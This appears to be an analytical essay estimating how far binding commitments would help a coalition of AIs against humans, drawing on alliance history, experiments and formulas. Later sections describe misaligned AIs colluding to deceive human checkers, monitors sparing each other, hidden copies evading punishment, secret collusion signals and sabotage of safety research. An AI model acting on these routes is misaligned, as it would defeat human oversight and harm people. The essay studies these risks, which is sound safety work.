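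Even two thirds may understate how reliable alliances are in general, because an aggressor has reason to attack states whose allies look unreliable. Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances are reliable. If aggressors attack 10 per cent of the reliable ones and 40 per cent of the others, each group faces eight attacks, and the measured reliability is 50 per cent instead of 80. This bias has probably grown, since Storm calculates that 53 per cent of defence alliances faced a test of this kind before 1945, but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003 did.

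### Would an unbreakable promise have saved the coalition?

Even if states break a third of their alliances, commitment problems may not cause a third of coalition failures. Some governments sign a treaty only because they know they can leave it. Others break their word when the coalition has already lost.

A failure belongs in the commitment share only if the parties would still have signed had breach been impossible, and the coalition would then have held. If they would have refused any unbreakable agreement, their interests probably conflicted. If they would have signed but the coalition would have collapsed anyway, the cause was something else, such as a stronger enemy. Whether they would have signed should be judged by what they knew at the time, since almost anyone would refuse a deal after learning that they had lost by it.

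The Balkan allies who fought over Macedonia in 1913 come fairly close to passing. Serbia and Bulgaria needed each other against the Ottomans in 1912, so they would probably have signed an unbreakable version of their treaty. Serbia would then have had to hand over the land it kept, and both would have had to accept the tsar's ruling on the disputed area. The main doubt is about Greece, which had allied with Bulgaria without agreeing how to divide the conquests, including the port of Salonika, which both wanted. But Bulgaria would have had much less reason to go to war if Serbia had complied, so this seems best classed as a commitment problem.

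The French armistice of June 1940 is harder to classify. In March Britain and France had promised not to make peace separately. Germany then overran much of France, and Britain offered a complete union of the two countries to keep France in the war. The French cabinet would not accept it. Paul Reynaud, the prime minister who had made the promise in March, resigned, and his successor Philippe Pétain asked for an armistice.

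Reynaud's government would probably have signed an unbreakable promise in March, because it feared being left to face Germany alone. The promise would have obliged France to fight on from North Africa with its fleet and whatever troops it could save. Britain would have kept an ally, but Germany would still have occupied mainland France. This counts as a commitment failure if the coalition failed when France left it, but not if it had already failed when the French army lost.

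In 1971 India defeated Pakistan, which lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Pakistan and the United States both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but their interests conflicted, and the Americans did not fight for Pakistan. The treaty obliged the United States to defend other members only against communist aggression, which India's attack was not. The United States had in effect agreed to oppose only the enemies it shared with Pakistan, and it would hardly have signed an unbreakable promise to fight India as well.

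Storm nevertheless counts the United States as committed to Pakistan's defence in that war, because of a separate agreement of 1959. That agreement left the two governments to decide together what action to take. Most American defence treaties are similarly loose. They typically require each party to act against the common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes". President Eisenhower, under whom the United States signed many of them, wanted to avoid commitments that restricted him too much. If he could have offered only unbreakable promises, he would presumably have offered fewer or narrower ones. Being able to make a binding promise does not make a president or an AI want to make one.

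The test attributes some failures to a lack of commitment even though they look like problems of private information. Two potential partners may refuse to deal because neither knows whether the other is loyal. But they care about loyalty only because a disloyal partner could betray them. If betrayal were impossible, they might sign without knowing whether the other was loyal. No promise, however, can resolve uncertainty about strength, which kept Russia and Japan from a deal in 1904.

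### Which promises states break

The evidence suggests that most broken treaties were sincere when signed, and so pass the first part of the test. A government has to give something up to form an alliance, so one that signs usually means to keep it. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, therefore looked for things that had changed between the signing and the war, using detailed data on alliances from 1816 to 1944. States were more likely to break their word if their power or their way of making policy had changed.

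This fits the French case, where defeat and a new government came within weeks of each other. It also fits the rule *B* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*). A state that has grown stronger may need its ally less, which lowers *F*, the value of future dealings. A new government may want different things, which can raise *B*, the gain from breach. So a promise made in good faith can satisfy the rule at first and fail it ten years later.

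An unbreakable commitment would do most good in such cases, but they also give governments a reason to avoid one, because a state that expects its circumstances to change may want a way out. For example, an ally might value a treaty at 10 and believe there is a 20 per cent chance that circumstances will turn against it. If it would then lose 30 by fighting, an unbreakable treaty is still worth signing, because 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4. If it would lose 60, the treaty is not worth signing, because 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. A treaty that the ally can abandon for a penalty of 20 is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, so the ally would sign it in either case and break it if circumstances turned against it.

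Leeds also found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate treaties, and argues that they suffer less for doing so. If that is right, harsher penalties should lead more states to keep their promises. Nieman and Gibler, however, argue that democracies look like better allies because they tend to live in peaceful surroundings, where nobody asks them to keep their promises. Those surroundings may also have allowed them to become democratic. This alternative explanation makes the comparison between regimes weaker evidence that penalties matter.

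### Wars with and without an enforcer

Quek ran a laboratory experiment to compare similar disputes with and without a perfect enforcer, which is rarely possible with historical cases. In it, 70 Harvard students bargained in pairs over ten points worth 50 cents each. Each player lost two points in a war. In the first stage the players were equally strong, so a war would give each 5 − 2 = 3 points. In the second stage Player A became stronger, and a war would give A 7 − 2 = 5 points and Player B only 3 − 2 = 1.

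Player A began by demanding a share of the ten points. If B agreed, they moved to the second stage, where A could change the demand in half of the rounds and the computer held A to it in the other half. When the demand was binding, A could demand 7 and B would do no worse by accepting the remaining 3 than by fighting. When A could change it, B had to expect that A would later demand 9 and leave only 1, so B did better by fighting at once for 3.

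Quek also varied what the players knew. Some knew that a war would cost the opponent two points. Others knew only their own cost, and believed that the computer had drawn the opponent's at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 4. Over the first ten rounds, the share of games that ended in war was as follows:

| | Opponent's cost known | Opponent's cost hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A could change the demand | 63% | 55% |
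| A could not change the demand | 17% | 23% |

Overall, 59 per cent of games ended in war without enforcement and 20 per cent with it. When Quek switched the rules after the fifth round, the share of games ending in war rose from 22 to 67 per cent among players who lost the enforcer and fell from 63 to 25 per cent among those who gained one.

The players seem to have fought for the reason the theory gives. Without an enforcer, 89 per cent of the wars came in the first stage, before the power shift. When players kept the peace at that stage, A went back on the agreement 93 per cent of the time. Most of the betrayed players then accepted the worse offer if it still paid more than a war.

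Hiding the opponent's cost made almost no difference. About 39 per cent of games ended in war when it was hidden and 40 per cent when it was known. But the experiment gave private information little chance to matter, so this result doesn't show that it seldom does. The hidden fact was much smaller than what the Russians misjudged in 1904, and every player's cost was actually two, whatever the opponents believed. With an enforcer, an A who calculated correctly would demand either 6 or 7. Each is worth 5.4 on average (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3), because A expects B to fight a demand of 6 20 per cent of the time and a demand of 7 40 per cent of the time. But a B whose cost is two would never do better by fighting either demand, so if both players calculated correctly, the missing information would have caused no wars.

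The result for commitment is much firmer, and it shows roughly what share of failures come from a lack of commitment. Making breach impossible removed 39 of every 59 wars, or 66 per cent. The reduction was 73 per cent when players knew each other's costs and 58 per cent when they did not.

These figures are probably too high for the world outside the experiment, because Quek built a commitment problem into every game. Yet they are surprisingly lower than theory predicts. Perfect enforcement should have ended war among players who knew each other's costs, but 17 per cent of those players' games still ended in war. Greedy demands may be part of the reason, since B was less likely to fight after a better initial offer, and some people will pay to punish a bad bargain even when it is binding.

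Quek also studied Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. After the Americans cut off its oil, Japan expected to weaken rapidly, and its leaders soon moved towards war. This suggests that the mechanism can operate when the stakes are far above 50 cents a point, although one case cannot show how often it does.

### Failures that are hard to count

Nobody appears to have directly measured the share of coalition failures caused by a lack of commitment. Quek observes that it is unclear how a researcher could code commitment problems from historical data without controversy. Rivals always have some private information, and without a court they can nearly always break a promise, so either problem could explain almost any failure.

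Powell warns that "commitment problem" explains nothing if it becomes a label for anything that happens where nobody enforces agreements. Powell recommends looking instead for a few specific mechanisms, above all a large and rapid shift in power. Such a shift can come from uneven growth, from an advantage for whoever attacks first, or from a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Anyone who claims that a coalition failed for lack of commitment should likewise identify who would have gained by breaking which promise, and when. Serbia's refusal to leave Macedonia meets this standard, while a general remark that the Balkan states distrusted each other would not.

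This standard should include more than broken promises. Powell also describes states that fight because deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Two members of a coalition might each spend 6 a year guarding against the other, when a fight would cost each of them 50 and end the threat. After nine years, each has spent 54 on guarding, more than the fight would have cost. Neither has broken a promise, but they wouldn't need guards if both could bind themselves not to attack, so this failure belongs in the commitment share.

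A more basic objection is that many wars end before either side has won a total military victory. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) reports that this was true of 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. If two states fought because they could not trust each other's promises, why could they trust the promises that ended the war? And if they made peace without solving this commitment problem, how could it have caused the war?

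Leventoğlu and Slantchev model a conflict in which each side can gain by a surprise attack. The threat of a long and ruinous war could deter such an attack, but this threat is not credible when both sides have so much to gain from an early peace. Fighting uses up their resources, which reduces the benefits of continuing the war. The threat to fight on can then become credible enough to make a settlement hold, sometimes after the two sides have lost more than the prize was worth.

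The model shows that a war caused by a commitment problem can end in a negotiated peace, though not that any particular war followed this course. It also suggests that when a coalition breaks up and its members later settle, commitment is a good explanation for the quarrel if they settled once neither had much left to seize, while private information is a better one if they settled after a battle had shown which was stronger. Powell notes that private information becomes a less convincing explanation as a conflict drags on, because after a few years each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

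The largest gap in the evidence is coalitions that never formed. In August 1939, British and French officers went to Moscow to discuss an alliance against Germany. The Soviets wanted to send troops through Poland, but the Poles refused because they feared the troops would never leave. An unbreakable Soviet promise to withdraw might have changed their minds. But Hitler was offering Stalin a large part of Poland and a chance to stay out of the war, which Britain and France could not match. Stalin accepted on 23 August. Lack of trust obstructed the alliance, but conflicting interests might well have prevented it anyway.

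Lists of broken treaties leave out coalitions that never formed because of distrust, so they could greatly understate how often lack of commitment is the cause of failure. Suppose that distrust prevents 40 of 100 possible coalitions from forming, and that 30 of the remaining 60 fail, five of them for lack of commitment. A researcher who studies only the coalitions that formed will attribute five of 30 failures, or 17 per cent, to lack of commitment. Including the 40 that never formed raises the share to 45 of 70, or 64 per cent. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, most pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate when suspicion was high, so there may be many such missing cases.

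### A range for the commitment share

Any figure is a judgement, but the evidence narrows it somewhat. A low value of 10 per cent is reasonable for coalitions whose main danger comes from outside. Levenstein and Suslow blamed cheating for the end of only six of their 81 cartels, or 7 per cent. The true share was probably a little higher, because some members confessed to the authorities after a quarrel.

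With some rough assumptions, the alliance data support a middle estimate of about 30 per cent for the share of coalition failures caused by lack of commitment. Of every 100 alliances called on in war, about 33 fail because a member breaks its promise. If half of the other 67 lose their wars, that adds about 33 failures, so broken promises account for half of the total. Of the three broken or missing promises examined above, one passed the test, one failed it, and the third was unclear. If half of all broken promises would pass, the commitment share is 25 per cent. Adding only five coalitions that never formed for lack of trust raises it to 30 per cent.

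Three cases are far too few to establish that half would pass. The calculation also counts every broken promise as a failed coalition, which Taiwan's experience in 1958 contradicts. Correcting this would lower the figure. But the calculation also counts every victorious coalition as a success, even though members later fought each other in 12 of the 26 that Phillips and Wolford studied. Correcting that would raise the figure, so there is no obvious reason to change the middle value.

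A high value of 60 per cent is slightly below the 66 per cent in Quek's experiment, where every pair faced a commitment problem. It could be right if many promising coalitions never form because their members are afraid to trust one another. A much higher value would mean that very few coalitions fail because their opponents are stronger, their members want incompatible things, or somebody talks to the police before joining.

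## Estimating the advantage over human coalitions

A rough calculation can show how much better a coalition would do if its members could bind themselves. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of the inputs for AIs.

Suppose a coalition needs its members to keep *n* promises, and human members break each one with probability *f*. A share *s* of those failures would not have happened if breach had been impossible, and an AI mechanism prevents a fraction *e* of that share. Human members then keep a promise with probability 1 − *f*, and AI members with probability 1 − *f* + *fse*. If the promises are independent, the AI coalition is more likely to hold together by a factor of

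[(1 − *f* + *fse*)/(1 − *f*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

When a war triggers an alliance promise, states break it about a third of the time, so *f* is 1/3. Because *f* counts only broken promises, *s* must be a share of broken promises, not of all failed coalitions. The cases examined earlier suggest that *s* is about 1/2, but there were only three, so the table also gives results for 1/4 and 3/4.

When *s* is 1/2, a perfect mechanism raises the chance that a single promise holds from 67 to 83 per cent, a factor of 1.25. If the coalition needs five promises to hold, the chance that all five do rises from 13 to 40 per cent, a factor of 3.1.

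| *s* | One promise, *e* = 1 | Five promises, *e* = 1 | Five promises, *e* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.13 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 3/4 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

These values of *s* fit the earlier range for whole coalitions fairly well. With five promises, a perfect mechanism would prevent 12, 31 or 59 per cent of all collapses, while the earlier range was 10 to 60 per cent, with a middle value of 30. The match is partly luck, since the earlier range also included coalitions that stayed together and lost.

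The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues designed, coded contracts closed about half the gap between what the players earned and the most they could have earned. Contracts did better in the simpler games of Tewolde and colleagues, but in both studies the researchers supplied the enforcer. For a last move, *e* could be close to zero if a member can tell the real moment from every test.

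### Promises that fail together

Partners often desert at the same time, for instance when a war starts to go badly. If all five promises are always kept or broken together, they amount to one promise, and the AI coalition is only 1.25 times as likely to hold together as the human one. If the promises are linked in this way half the time and independent otherwise, the human coalition has a 40 per cent chance of holding together and the AI coalition 62 per cent, which is about 1.5 times as high.

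The factor also shrinks if the plan needs only four of the five promises to be kept, whichever four they are. Humans then have a 46 per cent chance of keeping enough promises and AI systems have an 80 per cent chance, a factor of 1.7. Human plotters know that their partners are unreliable, so they can look for plans that tolerate a betrayal or need fewer promises. With ten essential promises the factor would be 9.3, but few humans would try such a plan, because their chance of keeping all ten would be less than 2 per cent.

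AIs' promises might also fail together because one program enforces them all. Suppose the program works perfectly half the time and is useless otherwise. The average factor is then about 2.0, slightly higher than the 1.8 for a mechanism that stops half of the preventable failures, each independently of the others. But AIs that had relied entirely on the program might have no other reason to trust each other when it failed. If the coalition always collapsed then, the factor would be 1.5.

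### Courts, and tools that humans can share

The value of 1/3 for *f* comes from states, which have no court above them. Many of the people who would oppose an AI coalition belong to companies and governments, where courts and superiors already punish people for breaking agreements. If this reduces *f* to 1/10 and *s* is still 1/2, a perfect mechanism would improve the chance of keeping five promises by a factor of only 1.3. The factor of 3.1 therefore applies to human groups that nobody polices, such as conspirators, rather than to the institutions that an AI coalition would have to defeat.

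Humans could use many of the same mechanisms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that transfer money when certain conditions hold, and points out that they work the same way for two humans as for two AI agents. Another example is the assurance contract, used by the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which nobody pays unless enough other people pledge. AI agents running companies could use such a contract to commit not to build systems above a certain level of ability without safeguards, as long as their competitors did the same, but human executives could sign one too.

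People might use AIs to bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI agent could carry out a promise with conditions too complex for an ordinary contract. Suppose such tools prevent half of the commitment failures among humans and all of them among AIs. With *s* at 1/2, humans would keep 75 per cent of their promises and AIs 83 per cent, and the factor for five promises would fall from 3.1 to 1.7.

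These tools also have drawbacks for humans. A leader who sets up a machine to carry out a threat can use it for extortion, and may be unable to call off the threat in a crisis. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that agents might cooperate at the expense of people who are worse at using the tools. Humans who adopt the tools late could therefore lose to other humans as well as to AIs.

### Hardware, copies and strength

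AIs' commitments may also depend on machines that humans can switch off. A 20 per cent chance of this lowers the factor from 3.1 to 2.4. Human plotters can also lose everything to a police raid, so only the extra risk to the AIs should count.

Owning the machines also gives humans something to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much AIs would leave to humans they did not care about. Human leverage comes from the output the AIs would lose without human help and the damage humans could do if bargaining failed. In the model, the AIs leave humans better off than before AI only if these two losses, as fractions of what the AIs could produce, add up to more than the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before.

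Suppose humans need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AIs would lose 30 per cent of their output without human help, they could accept a bargain that gave humans more than 20 per cent, although humans might have to settle for less. If the AIs would lose only 10 per cent, and humans could destroy another 5, no such bargain is possible. New robots and chip factories would make the AIs less dependent on humans, but better commitment among the AIs would not do so by itself.

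People also have leverage only if they control something the AIs cannot get elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several groups can sell the same input, each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. To get a better price, the sellers would have to stay united as a cartel. AIs that needed chips made by humans could split a coalition of chip-making countries, as a ruler splits a group of plotters.

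The formula can also understate how well AIs would cooperate, because it measures only what a binding mechanism adds, and copies of one model may not need one. If copies broke only 5 per cent of their promises without a mechanism, they would keep all five promises 77 per cent of the time, which is 5.9 times the human figure. A perfect mechanism would raise this only to 88 per cent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of them copies of one model, cooperated without contracts, but they had little to gain by betraying each other.

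Finally, a coalition that holds together can still lose. Suppose a completely loyal coalition would have a 10 per cent chance of defeating its opponents. With five promises to keep, the overall chance of success is about 1.3 per cent for humans and 4.0 per cent for AIs. The AIs are still 3.1 times as likely to succeed as the humans, but they would probably fail. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two allied AIs with access to weapons in several countries put their chance of taking over at 10 per cent and decide to use the threat to negotiate instead.

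Nor does commitment among existing members stop a candidate from reporting their first approach, a risk that AI plotters would share with human ones.

### Are AIs likely to coordinate better than humans?

The calculation so far mostly assumes that AIs without a special mechanism would break promises as often as humans do. Dai gives a general reason to expect AIs to do better, even without merging utility functions. Evolution produced human minds from a narrow range of possibilities, while AI designers can search a much wider one. Some minds in that range should be far better at coordinating than humans, and designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. Dai accepts that designers might have to sacrifice this ability for something else they value, but sees no particular reason to expect it.

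Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face, though he was open to argument. He pointed out that coordination depends on many things besides shared values, as the laboratory mergers also showed. Evolution gives another reason for doubt, because animals that cooperate can do well as a group, but an animal that takes the benefits without contributing can do even better. The ability to coordinate therefore helps an AI only if something makes its partners reciprocate. Dai means cooperation with such a mechanism, so the general argument depends partly on whether the mechanisms work.

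Dai's argument seems right about what is possible, but it is of little use for predicting timing. The first AIs capable of threatening humans will come from a few companies' training runs, not from a long search through all possible minds. Developers want agents that work well in teams, which favours Dai's prediction, but a developer that fears collusion has a reason to avoid models that coordinate too readily with outsiders.

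Greater intelligence should also make AIs better at cheating. Dai replies that their potential victims would also be better at detecting it, so AIs need not be better at cheating each other than humans are. That is reasonable, but if the two abilities grow equally, greater intelligence alone does not change *f*.

AI systems may even start at a disadvantage because they are harder to punish. Others can find and imprison a human traitor, but an AI might leave a copy on another continent and continue under a new name. Suppose a member can gain 30 by betraying its partners, and has a 0.8 chance of being caught and losing 50. A human's expected loss is 40, so they stay loyal. An AI with a hidden copy that would halve the loss expects to lose only 20, so it betrays its partners.

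If this makes *f* as high as 1/2 for AIs, their advantage depends much more on the mechanism. Suppose three quarters of their failures come from a lack of commitment. For five promises, a mechanism that prevented all of these failures would still give AIs an advantage over humans of a factor of 3.9. A mechanism that prevented half of them would give a factor of only 1.2, and one that prevented fewer than 44 per cent would leave AIs worse off than humans.

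### Would AIs bargain without humans?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans could not join a coordination scheme among superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) because humans cannot reason reliably about such AIs' code. He writes that if there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, the natural outcome would be for them all to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

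Yudkowsky illustrates why setting AIs to check one another might fail. An AI that secretly wants only staples designs tiny machines for humans, and another that secretly wants only paperclips checks the design. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through, without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the humans, who could not have verified a similar promise.

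The example shows why different goals do not guarantee rivalry. It also assumes that the checker can verify how the designer will behave after both have won, which is the ability most in doubt. Yudkowsky applies the argument to AIs that have become able to reason about each other's code. Earlier AIs might be able to help humans check designs without being able to make this kind of deal.

Having AIs check each other could also fail even if they make no deal. In one of Mohseni's models, AIs that care about humans leave them a share of resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and so spread faster unless monitors stop them. The monitors are themselves AIs, and the misaligned ones never report each other. Suppose the caring AIs leave humans 20 per cent, and monitors who were all honest would catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80 per cent of their resources, an average loss of 40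 per cent. That loss shrinks as more of the monitors are misaligned, so misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

European colonialism suggests that rivals can defeat outsiders without being especially good at cooperating. The European powers fought one another for centuries, yet in the late nineteenth century they divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. The rules that kept this peace did not protect African rulers, even those who had signed treaties with Europeans. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's hope that laws AIs use among themselves would also protect human property.

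But the Europeans won mainly because they were stronger, and each power could conquer a territory without relying on the others' promises. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that better commitment would make a large difference. Rivalry between the powers also helped some weaker states. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies and stayed independent, though it had to give up land to both.

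*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) examines a more hopeful comparison, in which many different AIs restrain each other like the branches of the American government. It points out that the AIs might deal with each other voluntarily, with checks and balances, while humans experienced them as an unrestrained government. Checks among AIs protect humans only if at least one AI has a reason to take their side.

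Some AIs may have a reason to side with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on misaligned AIs to betray one another. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* replies that AIs partly aligned with humans would probably ally with them, and that misaligned AIs might form a rival coalition in response. This is plausible if developers give some AIs a lasting concern for people. Otherwise, humans have to compete for allies by offering them something.

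An AI that cares about humans could also negotiate for people who cannot read another AI's code. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI loyal to the United States makes a secret deal with two misaligned AIs. The misaligned AIs take 75 per cent of outer space between them, and the loyal AI keeps Earth and the rest of space for its own side. The American government knows about the deal, but China and the few other countries that sign a public treaty with the United States do not. The scenario suggests that humans with a trustworthy AI might get a place in the bargaining, while those without one would have to accept whatever the others decided.

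### Making AIs a better offer

How much humans would have to offer an AI depends on what it wants. Suppose an alliance of five AIs has a 40 per cent chance of taking over, after which each member would get a fifth of all resources. Each member's expected share is then 8 per cent. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity will side with humans only if they offer more than 8 per cent, or more than 16 per cent if it thinks there is an even chance that the humans will keep their word. An AI that would be satisfied with 1 per cent would accept a promise of that much with an even chance of being kept, because the alliance has only a 40 per cent chance of winning.

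Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes such offers for misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over on their own. The AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or disclose the secret signals AIs use to collude. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, since an AI cannot enforce a contract in court. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

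Such an AI expects more capable models to replace it, and might hope that one of them will take over and reward it for its help. But humans can make it an offer now, whereas it can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet. This advantage matters because a recruit that has bound itself to one coalition can't accept later offers from another. The advantage would be weaker if successive models had similar goals, since the AI might then help its successor without expecting a reward.

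The main difficulty is making the offer believable. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the developer can learn that it is misaligned while the AI forgets the conversation. Humans can offer more to make up for the AI's doubt, but an offer that seems too generous is also hard to believe.

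*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) treats a deal as worthless unless both sides gain and both are believable. A company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very quickly, there may also be little time between when developers can control an AI without paying it and when it is too powerful to buy off. The post recommends starting with exchanges that both sides can complete soon, such as payment for evidence of past sabotage that researchers can check immediately. This seems sensible because those deals need less trust and could give later AIs a reason to believe larger offers.

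Even moderately attractive offers could weaken a coalition substantially. If they gave each of the five AIs a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot before committing itself, all five would stay silent only 59 per cent of the time, and the coalition's advantage over human plotters would fall from a factor of 3.1 to 1.8.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a broader bargain, a social contract between humans and AIs that gives the AIs legal personhood and makes cooperation worthwhile for both sides. She favors this over coercion because developers who threaten to modify or delete misaligned AIs give those AIs a reason to hide their aims, and because, she argues, the threat works only while humans keep an advantage in information and physical power.

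Mohseni doubts that legal rights could protect humans for long. An AI that can own property and make contracts has a reason to respect the law only while trading with humans is worth more than taking what they have. Once it no longer needs them, someone has to enforce the law against it, and the enforcer may be another AI. The two views are compatible for AIs that still depend on humans, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a contract can replace alignment.

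Mohseni's model also suggests that long-term agreements are best made while humans can still halt AI development. If humans expect to be worse off once AIs become independent, they have a reason to halt development even when both sides could gain by continuing. An AI that could bind itself to a later division of the gains would remove that reason. Humans would get better terms by agreeing early, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. But the agreement would still have to bind an AI that might one day outwit whoever enforced it.
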